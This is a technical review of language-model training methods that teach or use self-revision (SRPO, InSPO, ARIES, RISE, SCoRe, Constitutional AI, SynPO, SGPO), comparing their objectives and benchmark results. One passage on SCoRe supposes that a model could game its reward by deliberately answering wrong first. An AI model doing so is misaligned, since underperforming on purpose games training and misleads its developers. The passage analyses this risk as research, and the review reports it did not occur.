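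The reviser then replaces A with C, C with B and B with A. Repeated revision would cycle forever, so Choi and colleagues' picture of steady progress towards an ideal answer can't hold for every kind of preference. Pásztor and colleagues regard the cycling as useful. If the three groups are equally large, three independent samples from the Nash policy include a given user's favourite 70% of the time, whereas a draft and two revisions always include it.

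Pásztor and colleagues use nearly the same game as SRPO. They call the generator the Leader and the reviser the Follower, and allow a separate penalty strength for each. The Follower's prompt contains the Leader's answer and an instruction to improve it. They sample drafts and revisions during training instead of solving the game in advance. A preference model or a judge model compares the samples, and both roles are updated at once, with a larger step size for the Follower. This takes far more computation than training on a fixed dataset, as SRPO does, but the comparisons cover answers the current model actually writes.

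Nash learning also samples during training. Munos and colleagues train a preference model that compares two answers, so Choi and colleagues aren't quite right to say that the method relies on a learned reward function. The preference model can still be wrong about unfamiliar answers, as can the one inside SRPO's reviser.

### InSPO: training with the alternative and answering without it

*InSPO* (intrinsic self-reflective preference optimisation; Li, Lan and Qi, 2025) also puts the other answer of the pair into the prompt, but the model never revises its outputs once in use.

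They begin with a weakness of methods that rank answers by an average over rival answers. Suppose answer P beats rival R 90% of the time and rival S 20% of the time, while answer Q beats each of them 56% of the time. If the rivals are equally common, Q has the higher average win probability (0.56 against 0.55), but P has the higher average log-odds (0.41 against 0.24). The best answer therefore depends on the choice of $\Psi$, which is a mathematical convenience. It also depends on the reference policy, which supplies the rivals in their set-up. If 90% of the rivals are R, P's average win probability rises to 0.83 and P scores higher on both measures.

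A policy that receives the rival as input does not need to average over rivals. It writes P against R and Q against S, whichever $\Psi$ the developer picks and however common each rival is. Li, Lan and Qi prove that this policy does at least as well as any policy that receives only the prompt. They also prove that including the rival brings no advantage if $\Psi(p(y\succ y'))$ is the difference between two scores, which for log-odds is the Bradley-Terry case.

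To turn this into a loss they add a KL penalty and assume that preferences follow

$$p(y\succ y') = \sigma\Big(2\big[r(y,y') - \beta\log Z(y')\big]\Big), \qquad Z(y') = \sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\!\big(r(y,y')/\beta\big)$$

where the reward $r(y,y')$ now depends on both answers. The best penalised policy is $\pi(y|y') = \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\exp(r(y,y')/\beta)/Z(y')$, so the log-odds that $y$ beats $y'$ equal $2\beta\log\frac{\pi(y|y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}$. The log-odds that $y'$ beats $y$ are the same number with the opposite sign. Averaging the two expressions for the log-odds and putting the result into the usual logistic loss gives

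$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{InSPO}} = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w|x,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l|x,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right)\right]$$

This is DPO's loss, except that the trained model's context for each answer also includes the other answer. Training makes the chosen answer more likely when the rejected one is in context, and the rejected answer less likely when the chosen one is in context. Unlike in SRPO, the reference policy is given only the prompt, and no term involves copying a draft. The same change works for IPO and other losses related to DPO. The longer inputs increase training time by about a fifth.

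Li, Lan and Qi's assumption about preferences is quite restrictive, although they call it mild because $r$ can be any function. In the earlier example, suppose the reference policy writes the paragraph and the lecture half the time each, the paragraph is preferred 73% of the time, and $\beta = 0.1$. The assumption then implies that the model, when shown the lecture, writes the paragraph with a probability of about 72, which is impossible because a probability can't exceed 1. With more answers to choose from, the assumption implies that the answers preferred to any given answer 73% of the time make up at most about 0.7% of what the reference policy writes.

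The loss can still fit such preferences, since it constrains only the difference between two log-ratios. But then, as with SRPO at $\alpha = 0$, the data don't determine the policy, because three answers give three equations for six unknowns. The proof that the best policy is independent of $\Psi$ and the reference policy doesn't carry over to the trained model either. It applies to the target without a KL penalty, and the penalty makes the best policy depend on the reference policy again.

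After training, the model receives only the prompt. Li, Lan and Qi justify this with an older idea called learning using privileged information, in which a learner sees helpful information during training that it won't have later. Here the privileged information is the alternative answer, and they argue that the ability to compare answers ends up in the shared weights. The model then answers in one pass, without generating a draft first.

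However, the InSPO loss never includes the trained model's probability of an answer given the prompt alone, which is the policy people use. Any improvement in that policy has to carry over from training on longer prompts, as it does for SRPO's generator when $\alpha = 1$. Li, Lan and Qi's theorems don't cover this step, so the evidence for it is benchmark scores, which mostly improved. They also tried averaging the InSPO loss with the ordinary DPO loss, which trains the prompt-only policy directly, and this version usually scored higher still.

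## Do models trained to revise produce better answers?

A model trained to revise usually produces a final answer that is better than its draft, at least after one revision. Sometimes the training improves the drafts too. A better draft takes no extra computation to generate, but a revised answer requires at least two completions. The user could spend that computation in other ways, such as sampling several answers and keeping the most common one.

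### SRPO on Reddit posts and news articles

Choi and colleagues first tested SRPO on summaries. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 116,000 human-written summaries of Reddit posts, then trained separate copies with SRPO, DPO and IPO on 93,000 preference pairs. Each copy wrote a summary, received it back in the revision prompt and wrote another, up to five times. GPT-4 compared the results with human-written summaries of 1,024 Reddit posts and 1,024 news articles from XSum, a dataset not used in training.

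On Reddit posts, SRPO did best after four revisions, but its lead over the other methods was modest. On XSum it reached a 90% win rate after five revisions, 15 points above DPO. DPO and IPO gained nothing from revising on either dataset.

Chance can't explain a 15-point gap, since with 1,024 articles it would move a 90% win rate by only about two points either way. But the human summaries in XSum are easy to beat, because they are single sentences and a judge may prefer almost any summary with more detail. For an article about a petition on graves in Wales, the human summary has 19 words, SRPO's draft has 20, and its revision has 36 because it adds a quotation from a minister. Revision doesn't always add length (another example shrinks from 44 words to 40), but Choi and colleagues report neither average lengths nor length-controlled win rates. Win rates also depend heavily on which human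 summaries are used. The DPO model that Rafailov and colleagues trained on Reddit summaries beat the human summaries for a different set of news articles only 36% of the time.

The DPO and IPO models also had little chance to gain from revising, because the revision prompt doesn't ask for an improvement and only SRPO had trained on its format. In the three examples Choi and colleagues print, the other models repeat their drafts word for word, except that IPO once swaps the order of two place names. The test is therefore weak evidence of how well a DPO model revises when asked to.

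One of those examples contains an error. SRPO summarises the article about graves accurately, but the DPO and IPO summaries are both about Vicky Pryce taking speeding points for her husband, the former MP Chris Huhne. Two models are unlikely to have invented the same court case, so they were probably given a different article. This matters only if the mix-up also affected the evaluation, where it would have lowered the scores of DPO and IPO. It can't have been very common, because DPO still won about 75% of its comparisons. However, if DPO were as good as SRPO, mismatching one article in six would be enough to cut its win rate from 90% to 75%. Choi and colleagues don't comment on the example.

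They also varied the mixing weight $\alpha$. The revision loss alone ($\alpha = 1$) nearly matched the best results, unlike the joint loss alone ($\alpha = 0$). The gain from repeated revision grew with $\alpha$, and mixing the losses helped a little more, mainly on XSum. (One equation in the paper gives $\alpha$ the opposite meaning, but the training loss and the discussion of this experiment agree on the one used here.)

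### SRPO on harder prompts

In a broader test, Choi and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on 53,000 chatbot conversations and then trained it on 64,000 UltraFeedback pairs. GPT-4o compared its answers to the 500 Arena-Hard prompts with those of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Meta's chat version of the same model. SRPO's win rate was 4 points higher than those of DPO and IPO without revision and 6 points higher after one revision, when it reached 56%. Further revisions lowered SRPO's win rate.

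They also compared SRPO directly with four other methods. RPO is DPO with an added SFT term on the chosen answers.

| SRPO's win rate against | DPO | IPO | RPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model revises | 53.7% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 63.1% |
| Both models revise once | 67.5% | 57.5% | 58.3% | 74.9% |

With 500 prompts, chance can move these figures by about four points, so SRPO's first answers are clearly better only than SimPO's. SRPO's lead is much larger after revision, but both models revise in that comparison. Its win rate against DPO rises from 53.7% to 67.5%, which could be because SRPO's answers get better, DPO's get worse, or both. DPO models can be used without revision, so a fairer test would compare SRPO's revised answers with DPO's first answers, but the paper has no such head-to-head test. The win rates also don't control for answer length.

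### ARIES adds length control

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, report some of the missing comparisons. Their method combines SRPO's loss for revising with the ordinary DPO loss for first answers:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ARIES}} = (1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} + \alpha\,\hat L_\dagger$$

An earlier SFT stage trains the model to write the chosen answer both from the prompt alone and from the prompt plus the rejected answer. The revision prompt tells the model to polish a good draft, or to discard a poor one and start again.

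Zeng and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 30,000 UltraFeedback pairs. They then ran two further rounds on the model's own outputs. For each new prompt the model wrote a draft and three successive revisions, and a reward model picked the best and worst of the four as a new preference pair. The iterative DPO baseline used the same reward model but chose from independent samples. In the table, "revised" means after three revisions:

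| Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled: first → revised | AlpacaEval 2, raw: first → revised | Arena-Hard: first → revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 17.9 → 18.3 | 16.7 → 12.6 | 16.5 → 12.6 |
| ARIES before the extra rounds | 19.1 → 28.8 | 18.6 → 27.1 | 17.4 → 23.5 |
| Iterative DPO, two rounds | 34.1 → 34.5 | 33.5 → 27.8 | 29.6 → 23.7 |
| ARIES, two rounds | 45.0 → 62.3 | 46.8 → 63.3 | 38.0 → 50.3 |

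Before the extra rounds, ARIES's first answers were barely better than DPO's, but revising them raised their length-controlled win rate by almost 10 points. This gain is better evidence for SRPO's revision loss than the XSum result, because longer answers can't easily explain it. The DPO models mostly failed to improve their drafts, even with explicit instructions. Their raw win rates fell while their length-controlled win rates held steady, which suggests that revising mainly shortened their answers.

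After two rounds, ARIES's first answers scored 10.9 points higher than iterative DPO's with length control. So training a model to revise can substantially improve its first answers when the revisions become training data. ARIES did worse when Zeng and colleagues built the new pairs from independent samples instead of revisions.

The revised score of 62.3 is higher than GPT-4o's 57.5 on the same leaderboard, but an 8-billion-parameter model that solves only half the problems in MATH is clearly less capable than GPT-4o. It also needed four completions per prompt to reach that score. The reward model used in training may also reward some of the same traits as the judge.

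Revision helped less and less on MATH itself. After the SFT stage, three revisions raised accuracy from 32.8% to 45.5%. By the end of training, first answers had reached 48.7% and revision added only 1.4 points. Much of the benefit of revising seems to have moved into the first answer. (Some of the early gain had nothing to do with training to revise, since an ordinary SFT model also went from 18.2% to 29.5%.)

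An ablation of ARIES complicates SRPO's finding that the revision loss was nearly enough on its own. When Zeng and colleagues removed the DPO loss, ARIES lost 6.7 points on first answers and 7.4 on revised ones. They attribute the drop in revised answers to the model starting from worse drafts.

### InSPO improves only the first answer

A model trained with InSPO is not given a draft at inference, so any benefit must appear in its first answer. Li and colleagues trained Mistral-7B-Instruct and Llama-3-8B-Instruct on about 60,000 UltraFeedback pairs. The averaged version in the table gives equal weight to the InSPO and DPO losses.

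| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | DPO | 26.8 | 24.9 | 16.3 |
| Mistral | InSPO | 29.9 | 29.4 | 23.9 |
| Mistral | Averaged | 29.6 | 29.7 | 25.7 |
| Llama-3 | DPO | 40.3 | 37.9 | 32.6 |
| Llama-3 | InSPO | 40.3 | 41.1 | 35.3 |
| Llama-3 | Averaged | 44.1 | 41.5 | 35.5 |

The improvement on Mistral remains after controlling for length, but on Llama-3 the basic version raises only the raw AlpacaEval score. Adding InSPO to SimPO had the same effect on Llama-3, where the raw win rate rose from 40.5 to 46.6 while the length-controlled rate stayed at 44.5. Much of the gain on Llama-3 is more likely due to length than to the genuine improvement in quality that Li and colleagues describe. In one of their examples, the prompt is a question about what language people speak in Argentina, and the InSPO model replies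 with a numbered list covering pronunciation, slang and the influence of Italian. The GPT-4 Turbo judge preferred this to two shorter answers that also said "Spanish".

The averaged version is more convincing, as it gained 3.8 points on Llama-3 with length control. But the paper gives conflicting accounts of who trained the baselines. According to the main text, the DPO scores come from models that other researchers had released, while according to an appendix, Li and colleagues trained the baselines themselves. The same InSPO configuration also has a raw AlpacaEval score of 39.9 in one table and 41.1 in another, so differences of about a point mean little.

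### Rewarding the gap between revision and draft

SRPO and ARIES learn from fixed pairs. An alternative is to let the model write revisions during training and reward each one for how much it improves on the draft. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Language Models to Implicitly Learn Self-Improvement*, did this with a method called PIT. For a draft $y$, the reviser $\pi_\dagger$ maximises

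$$\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_\dagger}\big[r_{\text{gap}}(x,y',y)\big] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\dagger\|\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $r_{\text{gap}}$ is a reward model that receives both answers and estimates how much better the revision is. They trained it on ordinary preference pairs. Its output should be highest when the chosen answer replaces the rejected one, lowest for the reverse, and in between when an answer replaces itself.

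PIT trains the reviser in two rounds of reinforcement learning, first on drafts from the preference dataset and then on drafts from the model whose answers it is meant to improve. On a dialogue dataset, the full method's revisions beat the original answers 14 percentage points more often than they lost to them. Using only the first round cut that margin to 4.4 points, and using only the second cut it to 0.2. The original answers were already much better than those in the dataset, so training on the dataset's drafts didn't prepare the reviser to improve them. SRPO trains only on drafts from its dataset, which might become a handicap for a model that writes much better answers than those in its data.

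The drafts come from a separate model, so PIT can improve only the final answer. Wang and colleagues compared it with Self-Refine, which prompts a model to criticise and then rewrite its answer, without training it to do so. GPT-4 slightly preferred Self-Refine and a small reward model slightly preferred PIT, but both differences could be chance. Human raters preferred PIT in 47% of comparisons and Self-Refine in 24%. Wang and colleagues attribute the disagreement to GPT-4's preference for long, detailed answers, which Self-Refine tends to write even when the details are irrelevant. Choi and colleagues used only GPT-4 to judge their summaries.

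Revising more than once helped PIT very little. On dialogue, the first revision raised the Elo rating (computed from wins and losses) from 921 to 1033, equivalent to beating the original response about 66% of the time. The next four revisions scored between 1016 and 1036. On Reddit summaries, the rating peaked at the second revision and then fell. SRPO's summaries kept improving for longer, but its Arena-Hard score peaked after one revision.

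### RISE trains on the model's own mistakes

Tasks with checkable answers avoid the problem of biased judges. Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Recursive Introspection*, trained models to make several attempts at a mathematics problem. Their method, RISE, first lets the model produce a series of attempts. It then pairs each series with a better next answer, which comes either from a stronger model or from the best of 16 samples from the model itself. Training maximises

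$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log\pi(\tilde y_t|s_t)\,\exp(r_t/\tau)\right]$$

This is weighted SFT, where $s_t$ contains the problem and the model's own earlier attempts, $\tilde y_t$ is the improved answer, and $r_t$ is 1 if that answer is correct and 0 otherwise. The constant $\tau$ sets how much more weight correct answers receive. In practice, Qu and colleagues also compare each weight with the average for the same problem, so that easy problems don't dominate.

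In use, the model makes five attempts and a majority vote decides the answer. The model has to retry even when it was right, and the vote can rescue a correct answer that a later attempt spoils. The natural comparison is a vote over five independent answers, which takes the same number of completions. These are the accuracies on GSM8K's school mathematics problems:

| Model | First answer | Vote over five independent answers | Vote over five successive attempts |
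|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, before RISE | 32.9 | 45.4 | 39.2 |
| After two rounds with a stronger teacher | 37.3 | 51.0 | 55.0 |
| Mistral 7B, before RISE | 33.7 | 49.4 | 39.0 |
| After one round with a stronger teacher | 35.3 | 50.6 | 59.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, before RISE | 45.3 | 69.7 | 52.5 |
| After one round on its own answers | 65.6 | 80.7 | 73.8 |

Llama 2 had already had some fine-tuning on a stronger model's multi-turn answers. With a teacher, RISE mostly improved later attempts, and successive attempts became a better use of computation than independent ones. Without a teacher, it mostly improved the first answer. Training raised Llama 3's first-answer score by 20.3 points, but increased the gain from retrying only from 7.2 to 8.2 points. Sampling five independent answers still worked better than making successive attempts.

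Qu and colleagues also offer some evidence that improving an answer is easier than producing the best one directly, which Choi and colleagues assert without testing. The training loss on the correct answer was lower when the model could condition on earlier attempts than when it had only the problem. Qu and colleagues attribute this to the extra computation that earlier attempts give the network. The comparison is not entirely fair, though, because an earlier attempt may already contain most of the correct answer.

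### SCoRe rewards a change from wrong to right

RISE still trains models to imitate improved answers, but Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) argue in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* that imitation isn't enough. They collected incorrect answers from Gemini 1.5 Flash, paired them with correct ones and fine-tuned the model on the pairs. The fine-tuned model got better at correcting the original model's mistakes but worse at correcting its own, because training had changed which mistakes it made.

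Plain reinforcement learning on two attempts had a different problem. Both attempts became more accurate, but the gap between them didn't grow, and the model learned not to change its first answer. The reward doesn't favour learning to correct, because a model can earn the full reward on training problems either by correcting a bad first attempt or by getting the first attempt right and repeating it.

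Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, tries to prevent this in two stages. Stage one rewards only the second attempt and penalises changes to the first:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(y_2)\big] - \beta_2\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

The reward $r$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Since the model can't gain by improving its first attempt, it has to learn to make a better second one. Stage two rewards both attempts, with the usual KL penalty, and adds a bonus of $c\,[r(y_2)-r(y_1)]$ to the second. With $c = 2$, the total rewards are:

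| First attempt | Second attempt | Reward without bonus | Reward with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | Wrong | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 1 | 3 |
| Right | Right | 2 | 2 |
| Right | Wrong | 1 | −1 |

The bonus heavily penalises changing a correct answer to a wrong one. It also makes the total reward higher for correcting a mistake than for being right twice, so in principle a model could earn more reward by getting its first answer wrong on purpose. First-attempt accuracy was 60.0% both with and without the bonus, so this doesn't seem to have happened.

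On 500 MATH problems, the accuracies were:

| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6 | 41.4 | −11.2 |
| SFT on wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4 | 54.2 | +1.8 |
| Reinforcement learning on single attempts | 61.8 | 59.4 | −2.4 |
| SCoRe without stage one | 59.2 | 61.4 | +2.2 |
| SCoRe without the bonus | 60.0 | 62.6 | +2.6 |
| SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | +4.4 |

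Kumar and colleagues report that their training method, SCoRe, improved self-correction by 15.6 points. Revising lowered the model's accuracy by 11.2 points before training and raised it by 4.4 points afterwards. Almost all of the improvement came from the model changing fewer right answers to wrong ones. It did this on 15.8% of problems before training and 1.4% afterwards. The share of problems on which it corrected a wrong answer rose only from 4.6% to 5.8%.

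The comparison with single-attempt training matters more to a user. That training reached 61.8% with one completion. SCoRe reached 64.4% with two, but the 2.6-point difference on 500 problems could be chance. The evidence for SCoRe is stronger in programming. On HumanEval, a set of short coding tasks, Gemini 1.0 Pro went from 52.4% on the first attempt to 64.6% on the second after SCoRe training. The first attempts were no better than the untrained model's 53.7%, so the whole gain came from revising. Revision also helped on MATH when the model could use 32 completions per problem. Voting over 32 independent answers added 7.4 points, while revising 16 answers once each and then voting added 10.5.

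### Can the model ignore its draft?

Choi and colleagues object that SCoRe rewards the correctness of the final answer, so the model can ignore the draft and write the best answer it can. SRPO instead rewards a revision for improving on the draft.

Kumar and colleagues worry about nearly the opposite failure, in which the model copies its first attempt. Their bonus discourages copying, but Choi and colleagues' objection is still correct as a statement about the objective. The reward for the first attempt is already fixed when the model writes the second, so the bonus widens the reward gap between better and worse second attempts without changing which one is best.

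The objection that a reviser may ignore the draft and start afresh matters less in practice. A mathematics problem has the same right answer whatever the draft says, so starting afresh is an acceptable way to reach it. SRPO's best reviser can also ignore the draft when every answer has a single underlying score. The objection is stronger for preferences that don't reduce to scores.

SCoRe's models also don't appear to ignore their drafts. In one example, a problem about the remainder after division by 7, the second attempt repeats the first almost word for word and corrects one arithmetic step. Nobody has compared SRPO and SCoRe on the same task, so it is unclear whether rewarding improvement over the draft produces a better reviser.

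### Revising within one answer

The RISE and SCoRe results are now mainly of historical interest. Llama 2 and Gemini 1.5 Flash are far behind current models, and MATH is no longer difficult for the best of them. Revision has also changed, because reasoning models draft and revise within a single completion. They write a long chain of thought before answering, in which they can try a method, find a mistake and start again. Developers commonly train them with reinforcement learning that rewards only a correct final answer, not the drafts or revisions that led to it.

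The collapse that Kumar and colleagues tried to prevent does little harm in this setting. A model can stop when its first answer is right, and it still has a reason to check its work if its first answers are often wrong. Sinha and colleagues found that errors planted in earlier turns did not disrupt reasoning models, which is consistent with this, although they didn't test revision itself.

The experiments on SRPO, ARIES, InSPO, PIT, RISE and SCoRe all used models without this kind of extended reasoning, so they don't establish how much a separate revision pass would add to a reasoning model's answer. It might add little in mathematics, where revision helped ARIES models less as their first answers improved. It may add more in open-ended writing, where ARIES's benefit from revising grew from about 10 points to 17 over the same training.

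## How are a model's revisions turned into training data?

Revising each answer takes extra computation every time someone uses the model. Developers can instead have the model revise its answers during training, then train it to write something closer to the revised answer on the first attempt. ARIES used a version of this approach, building new preference pairs from the model's own drafts and revisions.

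Suppose a model writes that the sky is blue because it reflects the sea, then revises its answer to say that air scatters sunlight. A developer could train the model to imitate the revision or to prefer it to the draft. Without a written revision, the developer could instead add a hint to the prompt, such as "the sea has nothing to do with it", and measure how the hint changes the probability of each token in the draft. Training then moves the model's probabilities without the hint towards its probabilities with the hint.

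| | Imitation | Preference pairs | Self-distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| What training keeps | The revision | The revision (chosen) and a worse answer (rejected) | The draft, with token probabilities computed using extra information |
| Usual loss | SFT | DPO or a relative of it | A divergence between two distributions at every token |
| Direct effect on "reflects the sea" | None | Less likely relative to the revision | Less likely from the word "reflects" |

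What the model gains depends largely on the source of the improvement, which might be a written rule, a person's comments, a stronger model or an error message.

### Rewriting answers under a written rule

Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, used imitation to make Anthropic's chat models less harmful without asking people to label harmful answers. They started with a model trained only to be helpful, which would assist with almost any request. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. People wrote about a quarter of the prompts, and a model wrote the rest.

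In one example, the prompt is a request for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends a fictional app called VeryEasyHack. When told to identify anything harmful, unethical or illegal in that answer, the model writes that hacking someone's wifi invades their privacy and may be against the law. It is then told to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, and the new version strongly advises against hacking and warns of legal trouble.

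Bai and colleagues paired each original question with its rewritten answer, discarded everything in between, and trained on the pairs with ordinary supervised fine-tuning. After training, the model should give answers like the rewritten ones without a draft or critique in its context.

In *Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback*, the model critiqued and rewrote its answer to each prompt four times, each time under one of 16 written principles picked at random. The training data included the revisions from all four steps, about 730,000 in total, and about 270,000 of the original model's answers to ordinary requests, added to keep the model helpful.

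Bai and colleagues measured the effect of repeated revision with preference models trained on human comparisons. Harmlessness scores rose with each of the four revisions, while pure helpfulness scores fell. Scores from a preference model trained on both kinds of comparison also rose at each step. When the researchers read the answers themselves, they found that the first revision had almost always removed most of the harm, and later improvements were harder to spot. They warn that higher scores are less reliable, so some of the later gains may not be real.

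The details of the rules and critiques mattered little. Using more principles made the revisions more varied but not less harmful. Large models did about as well when they rewrote an answer without criticising it first, and their critiques were often inaccurate or exaggerated. The helpful model could evidently already recognise a harmful answer, and needed only an instruction to avoid writing one. Fine-tuning on the revisions made it avoid harmful answers by default.

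Crowdworkers found the model fine-tuned by imitation alone less harmful than the helpful-only model, but more harmful than a model trained with reinforcement learning on human judgements of harm. It was also less helpful than either. Bai and colleagues therefore used it as the starting point for reinforcement learning, in which another AI model judged which of two answers was less harmful. This produced their least harmful models.

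### Comments written by people

A model can't correct a mistake it can't recognise. In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) had people supply the criticism instead, a method called imitation learning from language feedback. An instruction-tuned version of GPT-3 summarised a Reddit post, and a person described the summary's most important shortcoming, such as a missing fact. The same model then used the comment to write five revisions.

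To choose among the five revisions, they asked the model whether each one incorporated the comment. They phrased the question in five ways and kept the revision with the highest average probability of "Yes". They then fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 to write the chosen revisions from the posts alone.

They derive this procedure from a weighted version of SFT. If revision $i$ has score $R_i$, its weight is

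$$w_i = \frac{e^{\lambda R_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda R_j}}$$

where $\lambda$ sets how strongly the weights favour high scores. For two revisions with scores of 0.9 and 0.8, the weights are 0.73 and 0.27 with $\lambda = 10$, but the better one has almost all the weight with $\lambda = 100$. Keeping only the best revision is the limit as $\lambda$ grows. The derivation assumes that the model was equally likely to write each of the revisions, which isn't true but avoids a probability that nobody can compute.

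Human raters compared the revisions with the original summaries:

| Revision | Preferred to the original summary | Fixes the main shortcoming |
|---|---|---|
| Written without a comment | 59.4% | 30.8% |
| Written with a comment | 63.9% | 49.6% |
| Best of five written with a comment | 69.1% | 57.4% |

About half of the final margin above 50% came from asking the model for an improvement without saying what was wrong. The comments mainly helped the model fix the specific problem a person had noticed. People who wrote summaries from scratch still avoided that problem more often than the model did, 74% of the time.

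The yes-or-no questions were a fairly weak way to choose a revision. Human raters preferred the revision chosen this way to a random one 56% of the time, compared with 65% for the longest revision. Scheurer and colleagues used the questions anyway, because favouring length suits this task but wouldn't suit every other task.

After fine-tuning on 5,000 revisions, the model's summaries beat human-written ones 31.3% of the time. Fine-tuning on the unrevised summaries gave 27.3%, and on human-written summaries 28.9%. Each figure has a standard error of 1.7 points, so even the four-point gain from revising is only suggestive. Using a reward model to pick the best of 64 summaries from the fine-tuned model raised the win rate to 50.8%. The data collection and human evaluations cost $40,000, which explains why most later methods have a model provide the corrections.

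### SynPO pairs a revision with an older answer

An imitation loss ignores the draft, even though the draft is a ready-made example of a worse answer. *Self-Boosting Large Language Models with Synthetic Preference Data* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2024) used revisions as the chosen answers in preference pairs. Its method, SynPO, starts with 18,000 UltraFeedback prompts and GPT-4 Turbo's answers to them.

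SynPO first trains a model to write new prompts from a few keywords, and generates 50,000 prompts per round. It then uses SFT to train a copy of the starting model as a reviser, which learns to turn the current model's answers to the 18,000 original prompts into GPT-4 Turbo's answers. The reviser then rewrites the current model's answers to the new prompts.

The revised answer becomes the chosen answer in a preference pair. The rejected answer comes from the starting model, from which Dong and colleagues restart training in every round, although they describe the pairs as answers before and after revision. After the first round, the rejected answer is therefore older and usually worse than the draft that was revised, which probably widens the quality gap as the current model improves. They use a small reward model to remove pairs whose two answers score too closely.

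Training uses SimPO, whose loss is

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi(y_w|x)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi(y_l|x)-\gamma\right)\right]$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in an answer and $\gamma$ is a target margin. Dividing by length makes the loss compare average log-probabilities per token. Dong and colleagues say that DPO would work as well.

These are the length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2 for Llama-3-8B, which had already had SFT on chatbot conversations:

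| Further training | Win rate |
|---|---|
| None | 5.4 |
| Original UltraFeedback pairs | 22.0 |
| Best and worst of five samples from the model, four rounds | 14.2 |
| SFT on the 18,000 GPT-4 Turbo answers | 20.1 |
| The same SFT, then pairs of GPT-4 Turbo's answers over the model's | 24.6 |
| SynPO, one round | 10.6 |
| SynPO, two rounds | 23.4 |
| SynPO, four rounds | 32.1 |

Using the same reward model to choose among the model's own samples raised the win rate much less than SynPO did, so the reviser seems to contribute something that selection can't. Much of that probably comes from GPT-4 Turbo, since training the model to imitate its 18,000 answers directly gave a win rate of 20.1. Dong and colleagues say they train the model only on synthetic data and use the original answers for validation, but those answers, which came from GPT-4 Turbo, are also the reviser's training targets. SynPO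 also trained on many more prompts than the methods that used only the 18,000 prompts, so the revisions may not explain all of its lead.

The improvement didn't extend to every task. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, Llama-3-8B rose from 51.9 to 55.7, while Mistral 7B fell from 34.7 to 31.1, with a low of 25.3 in the third round. Dong and colleagues attribute Mistral's decline to the smaller reward model that filtered its pairs, which was worse at removing wrong answers.

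### SGPO teaches small improvements

SynPO trains its reviser to produce what GPT-4 Turbo would have written, which may be very different from the draft. In *SGPO*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2025) train a reviser to make smaller changes, and use the same network for writing and revising.

For each of about 7,000 prompts, the model writes a draft. Lee and colleagues give GPT-4 Turbo the draft and a high-quality reference answer, and instruct it to improve the draft while changing as little text as possible and not exceeding the quality of the reference. When GPT-4 Turbo judged the resulting answers, it preferred them to the drafts 87% of the time and to the references about half the time. Lee and colleagues also add answers that GPT-4 Turbo wrote from the prompts alone, to make the targets more varied.

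They then remove targets that the model would be very unlikely to write. They measure this with perplexity:

$$\mathrm{PPL}(y|x)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{|y|}\log\pi(y|x)\right)$$

A perplexity of 5 means the model is on average about as uncertain as if it were choosing between five equally likely tokens. The filter finds the first and third quartiles of the perplexities, $Q_1$ and $Q_3$, and keeps targets whose perplexity is between $Q_1 - 1.5(Q_3-Q_1)$ and $Q_3 + 1.5(Q_3-Q_1)$. If the quartiles are 4 and 8, for example, the limits are −2 and 14. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so here the filter removes only the least likely targets. The filter left about 13,000 targets for Qwen2.5-7B and 11,600 for Llama-3-8B.

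SFT then trains the model to produce each target from the prompt and the draft. Lee and colleagues leave the reference answer out of the input at this stage because the model might learn to copy it.

The trained network next answers about 61,000 UltraFeedback prompts and revises each answer, this time with a reference answer in the prompt. In one example, the task is to decide whether a sentence about typography contains a proper noun. The draft answer is "True", and the revision corrects this to "False" and adds a short explanation. DPO treats the revision as chosen and the draft as rejected, with the network itself as the reference policy.

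| Model | Training | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | SFT | 5.8 | 4.0 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DPO on UltraFeedback | 9.2 | 9.9 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | SGPO | 25.2 | 29.6 | 41.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | SFT | 7.3 | 4.7 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | DPO on UltraFeedback | 14.3 | 12.3 | 12.7 |
| Llama-3-8B | SGPO | 20.6 | 26.2 | 21.8 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, SGPO beat DPO by 16.0 points on AlpacaEval 2 with length control and by 17.3 on Arena-Hard. For Llama-3-8B, the leads were 6.3 and 9.1. (The paper's introduction gives the Arena-Hard lead for Llama as 13.9, which is actually the lead in raw AlpacaEval score.)

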